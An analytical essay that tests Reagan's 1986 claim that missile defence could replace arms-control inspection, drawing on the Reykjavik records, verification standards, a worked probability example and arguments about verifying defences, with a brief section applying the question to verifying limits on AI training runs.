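# Whether protective deployments can replace inspection in arms control

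## The claim that a defence can take the place of inspectors

States that agree to limit or give up certain weapons want a way to check that the others are complying, and they usually use inspectors, satellites or both. In October 1986, US president Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and discussed scrapping all their ballistic missiles within ten years. On 14 October, just after his return, Reagan (1986) argued in *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Broadcast Journalists* that the guarantee against cheating on such a deal would be the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. "You wouldn't have to be suspiciously watching each other," he told the journalists, to see whether the other side had started to replace its missiles.

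The evening before, in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan had compared SDI to the gas masks that countries kept after they outlawed poison gas following the First World War. He also called it America's "insurance policy" that the Soviet Union would honour its commitments. These are weaker claims than the remark about watching, because someone who keeps a gas mask in case the ban fails can still look for gas.

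At Reykjavik, Reagan also negotiated as if inspectors would be needed. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of the talks on 11 October, he called verification essential. For intermediate-range missiles, he wanted data exchanged before and after the reductions, observers present when missiles were destroyed, and continued monitoring of the rest, including on-site inspection. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet side would want verification "three times more than the U.S. side". In the last session, Reagan assumed that verification would confirm the absence of ballistic missiles after ten years, and asked for a defence as well in case somebody later built new ones (U.S. Department of State, *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session*, 1986). The summit broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI testing to the laboratory for those ten years. The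 National Security Archive (2006) concluded from the American and Soviet documents that, even with that settled, the deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had yet developed.

The boldest version of the claim is an answer to a reporter's question, and the person who gave it had asked for more caution in private. The claim still deserves careful consideration because inspection has been so hard to agree on. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, traced the quarrel back to 1946, when the United States wanted international ownership or management of dangerous atomic facilities in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union would accept controls only after the bombs were destroyed. Finkelstein thought the Soviet reluctance understandable, since Soviet military strength and the Soviet system of government depended on secrecy far more than their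 Western counterparts did. He doubted that even the United States could easily accept inspectors who might compromise its industrial secrets. A defence that made inspectors unnecessary would remove a real obstacle, but it might not produce a treaty. Finkelstein also suspected that the two governments sometimes chose to quarrel about inspection because neither was ready to bargain over the weapons.

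### Terms

*Verification* is the whole process of deciding whether a party keeps an agreement, from gathering information to judging it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, the two governments exchanged data and inspected each other's sites, and then each made its own political judgement about whether the other had complied. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, concluded from three American-Soviet treaties that success in settling compliance disputes often depended on politics rather than on technical matters.

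*Monitoring* means gathering the information that verification depends on. For instance, the stations set up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty include underwater microphones that pick up the pressure waves of a nuclear explosion at sea.

*On-site inspection* is a visit or permanent presence by staff of another party or an international body at a place the agreement covers. INF inspectors made "close-out" visits to confirm that the banned missiles had gone from a site, and the treaty also provided for continuous monitoring at the gates of a missile factory. Such visits are intrusive. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that inspectors at a military base may see weapons the treaty does not cover, and that inspectors at a chemical plant may learn commercially valuable information. Some treaties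 therefore let the host shroud items that inspectors do not need to see.

*National technical means* are a state's remote sensing and intelligence, such as satellites, radar and seismographs, used without entering the other side's territory. Several Cold War treaties relied on them alone. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, each party had to take the covers off its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could confirm the type of missile inside.

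A *protective deployment* is a system or measure that limits the harm an attack or accident can do, such as missile interceptors, gas masks, vaccines or hardened software. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences. As it stood in 1986, it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one small interceptor site each, and the Soviet Union had built its site around Moscow.

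*Breakout* is a rapid move beyond an agreement's limits, made either openly or from hidden preparations. Reagan feared that the large radar the Soviet Union had built at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, would make one possible. He believed it was a critical part of a network that would guide interceptors across the whole country, and the ABM Treaty forbade such a nationwide defence. Once the radars were built, a government would only need to add the interceptors.

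### What inspection is for

Finkelstein in 1962 and UNIDIR four decades later gave much the same reasons why states want inspection: warning, deterrence and reassurance.

The warning has to come early enough to be useful. UNIDIR's test is whether the other parties would probably learn of a "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. On this understanding, a *significant violation* is one large enough to change the other parties' security before they can respond. Significance depends on timing as well as size. The other parties may be able to live with a breach if they learn of it with a year to offset it, but may not if they learn of the same breach in the first week of a war. Significance also depends on who the parties are, because a state treats a breach by an enemy as dangerous when it would overlook the same breach by an ally.

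Inspection deters cheating through the risk of being caught, so it need not be perfect. A government considering cheating can never be certain that it will escape notice, or for how long. Several independent sources of information make cheating riskier, because the government has to fool all of them at once. UNIDIR acknowledges that inspectors will not deter a government that does not mind being caught. States must therefore have other measures ready, including enforcement, mutual assistance and "alternative means of defence". UNIDIR's scheme keeps inspection and adds protection in case deterrence fails.

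The third job is to assure a state's own public and its allies that the bargain is sound. At Reykjavik, when two treaties limiting nuclear explosions still awaited American ratification, Reagan told Gorbachev that unless Moscow accepted better verification, he would ask the Senate to consent only with a reservation that the treaties would not take effect until he had certified that they could be effectively verified. Gorbachev said that his own people and allies would not understand it if the Soviet Union began to disarm while the ABM Treaty was breaking down. Later, according to Woolf (2011) in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, many analysts in both countries supported talks on a new START treaty so that parts of the old treaty's monitoring and verification regime could continue.

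Interceptors do some of these jobs better than others. They give no warning of a violation, although they may make warning less urgent. They can deter violations if they make a hidden missile hardly worth the cost of building. They can reassure the public that it is safe, but a senator cannot learn from them whether the other side is keeping its word.

### The argument in four premises

Reagan never set the argument out step by step. To get from "we have a defence" to "we need no inspectors", one has to accept all of the following:

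1. States want inspection because hidden violations could do them harm.
2. A defence cuts that harm to a tolerable level.
3. The defence needs no inspection of its own.
4. Cheating offers no other gain that the defence leaves untouched.

The opening premise is largely right. According to UNIDIR, how certain parties want to be of detecting a violation depends on how dangerous they think it would be. The premise accounts for warning and much of deterrence, but leaves out assurance almost entirely. It also leaves out what a violation reveals about the other government's intentions. UNIDIR notes that where distrust is high, parties may see even small or unintentional breaches as dangerous, presumably because they read intent into them. A defence may make a breach harmless without making it any less alarming as a sign of intent.

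Whether a defence can reduce the harm enough is partly a technical question, and nobody could answer it in 1986. SDI was still a research programme, and Reagan had only his scientists' conviction that a system could be ready in "several years". The strength of his version of the argument was that he proposed to deploy the defence after both sides had eliminated their ballistic missiles, so it would face a few hidden or rebuilt missiles rather than the thousands of warheads then in service. The number of hidden missiles a defence can make tolerable depends on its *leakage*, the share of an attack that gets through.

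The claim also depends on the attack coming by the route that the defence covers. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev asked what would happen if missiles were eliminated but nuclear-armed bombers remained. Reagan had argued that bombers are slow and have to get past air defences, which is a fair reply about surprise attack. But Reagan also took the question to show that the two sides should not stop at missiles, and each further limit would have its own verification problem.

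The Reykjavik record counts most strongly against the idea that the defence itself needs no checking. Governments that distrust each other enough to want a defence also have reason to distrust each other's defences. Reagan acknowledged two Soviet fears: that the United States might strike first and then use its shield to stop the retaliation, and that it might turn weapons in space against targets on the ground. In response, he proposed that the two sides eliminate the missiles that made a first strike possible, that Soviet observers attend the tests of SDI, and that the United States share the benefits of the finished system. Gorbachev said he could not take the promise of sharing seriously from a country that would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. By offering to admit observers, Reagan was proposing something very like inspection of the defence, which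 he had to do to make it acceptable to the other side. The violation he pressed hardest that week, the Krasnoyarsk radar, also concerned a defence.

The last premise is easy to miss because it concerns what the cheat gains, not what the victim loses. If Reagan was right about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union stood to gain some protection against American retaliation, and American interceptors, however good, would not have removed that protection. A hidden force can also put pressure on countries the defence does not cover. At Reykjavik, Reagan worried about Soviet SS-20 missiles in Asia, which were mobile and could threaten Europe. A defence that covered only American territory would not have removed that threat.

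### Replacement, reduction and dependence

Three conclusions tend to run together in this debate, and they ask for very different amounts of evidence.

In his remark of 14 October, Reagan claimed that protection *replaces* inspection. This claim holds only if all four premises are fully true. If the defence stops hidden missiles but must itself be inspected, inspectors are still needed, at radar sites and test ranges instead of missile factories. If it stops the attack but a party that cheats still gains some other advantage, the other parties still have a reason to inspect.

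The claim that protection *reduces* the amount of inspection needed is more modest, and UNIDIR's account of how much verification is enough supports it. On that account, the amount depends on the kind of weapon, the likelihood that a party will cheat, the trust between the parties, and the severity of the consequences of cheating. A good defence makes those consequences less severe. If only a larger violation would now be dangerous, a state may accept monitoring by satellite where it would once have insisted on inspectors at the factory gate. The premises need to hold only in part for this claim to succeed, so long as the defence does not itself require so much checking that the reduction is lost.

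A third position is that protection works only alongside inspection. An interceptor force that can deal with ten missiles is of little use against a thousand, and the defender needs monitoring to know which it faces. Reagan came close to this position in the closing session at Reykjavik, where he argued that verification would establish that the missiles were gone and the defence would guard against anyone who came along later. On this view, a government that gave up inspection because it had a defence would weaken that defence.

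A negotiator who believes that a defence can replace inspection will drop the inspection clauses from the draft. One who believes that it only reduces the need for inspection will bargain for fewer or less intrusive clauses, and one who believes that the defence depends on inspection will not rely on the defence until inspectors have access. Showing that an interceptor makes ten hidden missiles tolerable considerably strengthens the case for reducing inspection, but it does not show that the defence can replace it.

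### Why the question now comes up for AI

A *training run* is the period of computation in which developers make an AI model by adjusting its internal values until its outputs fit the data. Large numbers of specialised chips do this work, often for weeks or months. The size of a run is usually given in *compute*, the computing power it uses, measured in operations or in chips. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system of notification at most, and one of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought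 the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. None of this limits training runs. An agreement that did would need some way of finding hidden ones, but inspectors in a data centre could see much that companies and armed forces want to keep secret, which makes it attractive to rely on hardened software or stocks of vaccine instead. The difficulty lies in the fourth premise. A model from a secret training run may keep most of its commercial and military value however well everyone else is protected, unlike a hidden missile, which is worth little to the state that hid it if it cannot get through.

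## How a missile defence changes the amount of cheating that matters

The second premise is that a defence cuts the harm from hidden violations to a tolerable level. American officials had to say what cheating they would tolerate each time they asked the Senate to approve an arms control treaty, and their answers show where a defence could make a difference.

### Adequate and effective verification

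Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known test of how much cheating matters in 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty. If the Soviet Union exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, he said, the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker applied much the same test to START I, asking for detection "well before it became a threat to national security". Fetter and Oelrich (2010), in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, quote both men and prefer their test to a demand that monitoring catch every violation. They thought no monitoring system could meet that stricter demand in the early years of a ban on nuclear weapons.

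A missile defence can count towards meeting Nitze's test because the test depends on what the victim can do about a violation. Interceptors are a response a state prepares in advance. If they can stop twenty missiles, the state is protected against that many illicit ones even if it discovers them late, or perhaps never.

Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter had asked for "adequate" verification, in roughly Nitze's sense. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that a "double bind" would deter Soviet cheating under the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II). Cheating on a scale small enough to escape notice would not be worth the political risk, and the United States would see anything larger in time to act. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the case for the SALT treaties rested on this reasoning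 under all three presidents, though one senator objected to Brown that "adequate" was too low a standard. A missile defence strengthens Brown's argument, because a cheater who expects interceptors to destroy some of its missiles has to hide more of them, and a larger hidden force is easier to find.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) took "effective" to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, the first head of Reagan's arms control agency, still wanted timely detection of real threats, but also treaty provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. Interceptors can help against such threats, but they don't make ambiguous situations less likely.

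Some critics of the SALT treaties objected to every violation, whatever its military effect. SIPRI describes a "legalistic" school that treated a treaty as a contract and argued that a government which lets small breaches pass will lose its credibility over large ones. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, makes a similar argument about New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010. She argues that if the treaty was significant when its supporters were urging the Senate to approve it, it cannot have become insignificant when Russia suspended it. A missile defence would not meet this objection, however many missiles it could intercept.

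The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes the worst case as an agreement that is hard to verify, with a partner that has cheated before, where the United States has little ability to deny a violator the benefits of cheating. A country whose missile defence can deny those benefits is in a better position even if its monitoring is no better.

### Why smaller arsenals need more inspection

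The size of violation that matters also depends on how many weapons the treaty allows. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, made this point in "Comprehensive Arms-Limitation Systems" (Daedalus, 1960) with a curve showing how much inspection a treaty needs at each stage of disarmament. The curve rises as the permitted arsenals shrink, because twenty hidden warheads threaten a disarmed country far more than one with thousands of its own.

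The amount of cheating tolerated can be very large. SIPRI discusses a proposal to end the production of explosive material for nuclear weapons. Its supporters would have called verification adequate if it could detect secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That amount, equal to one per cent of the stockpile a year, was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown did not dispute the strategic logic, but he thought a president who defended such a figure would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

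Wiesner's curve is a sketch with no measured values. Fetter and Oelrich give reasons to doubt that it climbs as steeply near zero as one might expect. They argue that a violator with one or two bombs could make threats, but would need dozens to stop other countries from striking back or rebuilding their own arsenals, and dozens more to allow for malfunctions, pre-emptive attack and successful defences. They put a militarily significant violation at several dozen to a hundred deliverable weapons. They looked at about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and found none in which the weapons clearly had a significant influence on the outcome. A violator that revealed its arsenal would have perhaps six months to two years to exploit it before others rebuilt theirs. Fetter and Oelrich acknowledge that this history proves little about a world without nuclear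 weapons, and many governments would find even one hidden bomb intolerable.

SIPRI treats the risk from a treaty provision as proportional to both the probability of a successful violation and the size of its consequences. Monitoring reduces the probability, and interceptors reduce the consequences. In principle, a state with a good defence can therefore move some way towards disarmament without the increase in inspection that Wiesner's curve would otherwise require.

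### Defence as insurance

In the 1960s, Donald Brennan, a mathematician, and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, both at the Hudson Institute, argued for missile defence as insurance against cheating. A country that could stop a small attack would have less to fear from a few missiles the other side had kept, so it could accept lower limits without perfect inspection. Jonathan Schell, a journalist, extended the idea to a complete ban in *The Abolition* (1984). States would give up their nuclear weapons but keep defences against them and the ability to build new weapons within weeks.

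Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, had long worried about the other half of Nitze's test. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he asked how a government would respond once it had found a violation. At a 1987 seminar on Reykjavik, he proposed that SDI have the modest aim of countering the small threat that would remain, from "clandestine missiles" or a breakout, after the two sides had abolished ballistic missiles. Spurgeon Keeny, in *The Impact of Defenses on Offensive Reduction Regimes*, contrasted this with other aims in the administration. Reagan still wanted a shield that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, while the attorney general wanted an early deployment that later administrations could not easily undo.

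In Iklé's version, as in Reagan's offer at Reykjavik, the defence would face only a small force. By Keeny's figures, each side then had 10,000 to 15,000 strategic weapons. A defence that stopped 99% of 10,000 warheads would let 100 through, and Keeny estimated that 100 one-megaton weapons would promptly kill 20 to 40 million Soviet citizens. The reductions therefore have to come before the defence is deployed, or at least keep pace with it. Keeny doubted that they could, because military planners who face an untried defence assume that it will work and keep extra missiles to get past it. Nitze himself expected the transition to be "very sticky".

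### A worked example

Suppose that the reductions have happened, and that a state will tolerate one arriving warhead on average if the other side fires everything it has hidden. Each hidden missile carries one warhead, and the defence stops each warhead with probability p. If there are h hidden missiles, an average of h × (1 − p) warheads arrive. Setting this equal to one gives the largest tolerable hidden force:

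h = 1/(1 − p)

Now suppose that the other side has 1,000 sites where it could hide missiles, with room for one at each. Inspectors choose sites at random and visit a fraction f of them. Each hidden missile escapes with probability 1 − f, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^h. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.1, which gives:

f = 1 − 0.1^(1/h)

The last column of the table repeats the sum for a 30% chance of finding one.

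| Interception rate | Tolerable hidden missiles | Sites to visit for a 90% chance | Sites to visit for a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 900 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 369 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 109 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 23 | 4 |

Without a defence, inspectors must visit 900 of the 1,000 sites to have a 90% chance of finding a single hidden missile. With a defence that stops 95% of warheads, a cheater needs twenty missiles to expect one warhead to get through, and inspectors have the same chance of finding at least one of the twenty after 109 visits. New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, under rules that Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, called the most intrusive ever negotiated for active nuclear forces. At that rate, 109 visits would take six years, and a cheater could move its missiles in the meantime.

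The required chance of detection affects the number of inspection visits as much as the interceptors do. SIPRI asks, in the case of secret nuclear tests, whether a state needs a 90% chance of catching a violation or whether 30% is enough to deter a government that fears exposure. It found no objective answer, because the answer depends on how hostile the parties are and what each would lose by being caught. If 30% is enough, a 95% defence brings the number of visits down to 18, the number New START allows each year.

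Setting the limit at one arriving warhead matters just as much. A government that accepted Fetter and Oelrich's reasoning and tolerated 50 hidden weapons with no defence would need only about 45 visits for a 90% chance of finding one. A government that tolerates only one arriving warhead would need a defence with a 98% interception rate to get the same saving. Much of the disagreement about how far defence can relax inspection is about how many nuclear weapons a country can tolerate.

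### Where the example breaks

If an enemy fires 20 missiles at a defence that stops each with a probability of 95%, an average of one warhead arrives, but there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A government that wanted a 90% chance of losing no city could tolerate only two hidden missiles, and its inspectors would have to visit about 680 sites. Few governments would call the loss of one city tolerable, so their standard would probably be closer to this stricter one.

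The example also treats interceptions as independent, but they all depend on the same radars, software and commanders. If there is a 10% chance that the whole defence fails at once, the chance that a given warhead arrives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%, up from 5%. The tolerable force falls from 20 missiles to about seven, and the number of visits rises from 109 to about 280. Better interceptors cannot make up for this, because the 10% chance of total failure would limit the tolerable force to ten missiles even if they never missed while the system was working.

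An enemy can try to make a missile defence fail. Keeny thought the best way to beat a defence was to attack its weak points, and he named the vulnerability of the main radars as one reason the United States had abandoned an earlier system, Safeguard/Sentinel. Satellites carrying sensors or weapons would be even more tempting targets, because an attacker could destroy them before firing any missiles.

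Decoys reduce the number of missiles a defence can tolerate. If a defence has 100 interceptors, each of which destroys its target 95% of the time, an attack by 20 single-warhead missiles lands one warhead on average. If every missile also releases nine decoys that the radars cannot tell from the warhead, the defence faces 200 objects and can fire at only half of them, so more than ten warheads arrive on average. The tolerable force falls to about ten missiles, because that is enough to use up the interceptors, and each hidden missile beyond that adds one arriving warhead. A modest undercount of the other side's missiles, which would be harmless if the defence had interceptors to spare, can therefore be disastrous.

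Gorbachev's question about bombers also applies to low-flying cruise missiles and to bombs in a ship's cargo hold. If one hidden weapon in ten bypasses the defence, the tolerable force is about seven, the same as with a 10% chance that the defence fails completely. A cheater that knew about the gap would be unlikely to stop at one in ten. Keeny expected a country facing a strong missile defence to put more effort into cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships.

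Reagan's proposed ban on ballistic missiles would have left many cruise missiles legal. Within months of Reykjavik, Gates sent the White House a study by American intelligence analysts of the world after such a ban (*Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President's Assistant*). The analysts calculated that the Soviet Union might need 5,000 to 8,000 cruise missiles to cover its targets, and up to 17,000 if the United States built extensive air defences. Interceptors designed for ballistic missiles would have protected the United States against cheating on the ban, but not against the much larger force of cruise missiles that the ban permitted.

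### What a state could hide

Inspectors can sample only the sites on their list, so visiting all 1,000 declared sites will not find missiles hidden elsewhere. The cheater can also put all 20 missiles in one large shed. Even if the shed is on the list, inspectors then have to visit 900 sites for a 90% chance of finding it, the same number as without a defence.

American analysts took the first possibility very seriously. In the study that Gates forwarded, they expressed low or very low confidence that the United States could detect offensive ballistic missiles stored at undeclared locations, even with fairly comprehensive on-site inspection. They thought the Soviet Union could store up to several hundred with little risk of discovery. Their recent experience was discouraging, as their estimates of how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had built but not deployed ranged from about 175 to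 525. They had also failed to settle whether some 50 SS-16 missiles were at Plesetsk, a major test range that American intelligence watched closely.

The United States had to supply the starting figures itself, which was part of the trouble. Dewey complained that the Soviet Union never released data on its weapons and only accepted or rejected Western estimates. The United States used satellites to count missile canisters and the garages that housed them, not the missiles themselves. If Moscow accepted an American estimate of 440 SS-20 launchers but had 800, inspectors could watch the destruction of every launcher on the list and still miss hundreds.

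Missiles in storage are less dangerous than missiles ready for use. The analysts expected a hidden stockpile to become less reliable over time if the ban also covered production and flight tests, and crews would struggle to train in secret. But they thought tests of permitted rockets, such as space launchers, might provide some cover. If the Soviet Union kept its design teams and some of its factories working on such rockets, it could rebuild a force of several hundred missiles within several years. The analysts could not tell whether American defences would grow fast enough to keep up.

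For missiles that were ready or nearly ready to fire, the analysts thought it prudent to plan for a hidden force of roughly 100 to 200 launchers moving by road, or about 50 moving by rail. Ten rail launchers would be hard to detect, but a hundred would probably be found. These figures allow a direct test of Brown's double bind. To do without inspectors, a state needs a defence that can handle the largest force its satellites and other intelligence might miss.

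At an interception rate of 99%, one warhead from a hundred single-warhead missiles would arrive, which just meets the example's standard. At 95%, five would arrive, or ten if there were 200 missiles. The rail launchers are worse because the analysts had in mind the SS-X-24 missile, which carried ten warheads. Fifty launchers would mean 500 warheads, and limiting arrivals to one would require an interception rate of 99.8%, unless the defence could destroy the missiles before they released their warheads. The analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union would use a hidden force against command centres, bomber airfields and ports, where even a few arriving warheads might prevent an American response.

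A smaller or poorer country could hide fewer missiles than this. But even where the numbers are favourable, a defence reduces only the number of visits. Random inspection deters cheating because any site might be next, so the other side must still declare all its sites and open any of them on request. A government that objects to foreign officers on its bases will find 23 visits easier to accept than 900, but it must still accept inspection in principle.

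### What interceptors have achieved

The American system built to stop intercontinental missiles has an interception rate well below the figures in the example. Its ground-based interceptors destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space. Between 1999 and the end of 2023 they hit the target in a little over half of their intercept tests, and only two of those tests used a target of intercontinental range. The military planned the tests in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a surprise attack by an enemy who has designed decoys to defeat it.

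Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the odds of stopping it, at least in theory. If one interceptor succeeds 57% of the time and the attempts are independent, four of them will stop a warhead nearly 97% of the time. The tolerable hidden force under the formula is then about 29 missiles. But the United States had only 44 of these interceptors in 2025, enough to fire four at each of 11 missiles, with none left for a twelfth. It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent, since a design fault or a convincing decoy that defeats the first interceptor will probably defeat the other three.

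The American Physical Society, whose 1987 review of SDI's laser and particle-beam weapons had been sceptical, examined missile defence again in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Its panel considered a North Korean attack with a small number of relatively unsophisticated missiles, which is close to the task Iklé had set. The panel found that few of the main difficulties had been solved and expected many to remain formidable over the next 15 years. This is especially damaging to the insurance argument because a limited defence is supposed to handle small attacks of this kind.

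In January 2025 US president Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. It would use interceptors in orbit as well as on the ground, so it might destroy a missile before it released its warheads and decoys. In May 2025, when the system did not yet exist, Trump put its cost at $175 billion and promised a success rate "very close to 100 percent".

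In the same month, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a constellation of space-based interceptors able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Orbiting interceptors are expensive because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, and an attacker who launches several missiles together from one place forces the defender to buy many more. In the example, the 95% defence can reduce the inspectors' visits to 109 only if it can cope with 20 hidden missiles.

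## Why the defence itself has to be verified

Even if interceptors could stop every missile a rival could hide, Reagan's claim would still depend on the third premise, that nobody needs to inspect the defence. The same interceptors would also protect against retaliation. A country that had them might feel safe enough to disarm or safe enough to attack, and its rival cannot tell which from the interceptors alone.

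### The most dangerous amount of defence

The year before Reykjavik, the Office of Technology Assessment (1985), which advised the US Congress, described five levels of missile defence in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*. It set aside for the moment whether anyone could build them and examined what would happen in a crisis if both superpowers had reached the same level.

| Level | What the defence could save | The office's view of a crisis |
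|---|---|---|
| No additional defence | Only what the ABM Treaty allowed each side to protect | Disputed: some feared for the land-based missiles, others trusted submarines and bombers to deter an attack |
| 1 | Some land-based missiles, few or no cities | Somewhat safer, if vulnerable missiles were a danger in the first place |
| 2, "either/or" | Most land-based missiles or a large part of the cities, but not both | Potentially very unstable |
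| 3 | Most land-based missiles and some cities | Quite stable, because retaliation would still be terrible |
| 4 | Almost everything | A nuclear crisis would seem out of the question |

The office was most worried about the either/or level, where each government might see a chance of survival only if it struck first. A speaker in *STAR WARS*, a published debate of the time, explained that a leaky defence copes much better with a small retaliatory attack than with a massive first strike. This puzzled the writer Lionel Abel, who thought that two countries with equally leaky defences ought to be as evenly matched as two with none.

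In an invented case that shows what Abel missed, two countries each have 300 land-based missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and another 500 warheads on submarines that nobody can find. Each country has a defence that can destroy 1,000 incoming warheads. One country fires 1,500 warheads at the other's silos, five at each. The victim's defence destroys two-thirds of them at random. A silo survives only if the defence destroys all five warheads aimed at it, which happens about 13% of the time. That leaves the victim with about 40 missiles, carrying 400 warheads, and the 500 warheads on its submarines. It fires all 900, and the attacker's defence destroys every one.

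The two defences are equal, but whichever country strikes first escapes unharmed. If neither had a defence, the 500 submarine warheads would land on the attacker whatever it did. No real defence would work so neatly, and a victim that concentrated its interceptors on chosen silos could save far more of them. George Chapline, a physicist in the same debate, doubted that anyone had made such arguments rigorously. But the office was concerned with what leaders might believe in a crisis, including about the other side's calculations.

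Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, concluded that the country might spend billions and buy "greater instability than the world has ever confronted in the atomic age". A Pentagon spokesman disagreed but admitted he had not seen the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*.

### An agreement nobody had drafted

The obvious remedy is a treaty that limits defences as well as missiles. In the invented case, suppose that each country may have only enough interceptors to stop 200 warheads. An attacker can still destroy practically every silo, but 300 submarine warheads get through in reply. If one country secretly builds enough interceptors to stop another 300, it can expect none to get through. Although the extra weapons are all defensive, this is a militarily significant violation by Nitze's test.

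The Office of Technology Assessment thought that defences would be much less likely to set off an arms race if both sides agreed on them in advance. The agreement would have to limit offensive weapons so that neither side became better at getting past the other's defence. It would also have to specify the design of each defence so that neither exceeded the agreed capability, and provide adequate means of verifying both the limits and the designs. The office reported that nobody had worked out in any detail how to write such an agreement, or suggested how to solve the problems of "measuring, comparing, and monitoring" such different forces, which had already hampered talks on offensive weapons alone.

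Defences are harder to measure than missiles because their strength depends on more than the number of interceptors. Two countries with 100 interceptors each may have very different defences if one has better radars, or software that can pick out a warhead among decoys. Even experts in the same government could disagree about what a rival was doing. In 1985 the Pentagon said that Soviet activities as a whole suggested possible preparations for a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials told Congress that they did not think such a deployment likely in the near term.

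The study also revealed that Reagan's argument was circular, because verification has to succeed before defence can replace it. The office saw no feasible way to save all or nearly all American cities from an unrestricted Soviet attack. It concluded that reaching the highest level would probably require both defences and negotiated deep cuts. While the cuts are under way, neither country's defence is good enough to make cheating harmless, so each needs to verify what the other has destroyed.

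Reagan's plan at Reykjavik put the cuts first, so it would have kept both countries away from the either/or level, at least for ballistic missiles, but they would have had to rely entirely on verification for ten years. His supporters could still argue that inspection might end after that. This is the most defensible form of the claim that defences can replace inspection, and it depends on whether a world of strong defences and few missiles would stay safe without inspectors.

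### Telling a shield from a weapon

In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis had already given a general account of when states can live with each other's weapons. The dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on two variables.

How much cheating a state can tolerate depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. If defence does, the state can answer a rival's new weapons with a smaller effort, so it can tolerate a fairly large violation, even one it discovers late. But when offence has the advantage, even a small lead may decide a war, so the state can tolerate very little cheating and has to find it early.

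The other variable is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a treaty can ban the weapons of attack and allow the rest. Any banned weapon found is then a clear warning. If the two kinds look alike, an inspector can count every weapon correctly and still not know what it is for. A cautious government will assume each one is meant for attack, so it will tolerate less cheating.

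Reagan's claim holds only if defence has the advantage and can be recognised as defence. Missile defence has trouble meeting the second condition. Each country relies on being able to destroy the other's cities in reply to an attack, so a defence of cities threatens the other side's security. A defence of missile silos threatens it much less, since it only ensures that the defender can retaliate. Some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union made its missiles harder to destroy. However, the same interceptors can protect either silos or cities, and nobody outside the defender's command knows which they are protecting.

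Some SDI weapons could also be used to attack. A laser or interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can probably also hit a satellite, which moves along a predictable path. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that some SDI demonstrations would take the form of anti-satellite tests to stay within the ABM Treaty. A Soviet observer would have had good reason to wonder whether such a test was for a missile defence or an anti-satellite weapon. Defensive research on germs raises a similar difficulty, since some of it resembles weapons work.

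Jervis also thought that inspection could meet a significant part of a state's need to protect itself, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of new ones. This reverses Reagan's substitution, since inspectors take the place of weapons. Inspectors may well offend the other side, but they do not frighten it as a shield does.

### Why near-perfect defences may need more checking

In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser challenged the case for defence even on the assumption that both superpowers acquired perfect or nearly perfect defences. He argued that their security would then become very sensitive to small changes. A hundred more or fewer warheads hardly change the damage a war would do when each country can land thousands on the other. But if each expects to land none, a country that finds a way to land ten can destroy ten cities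 while remaining safe itself.

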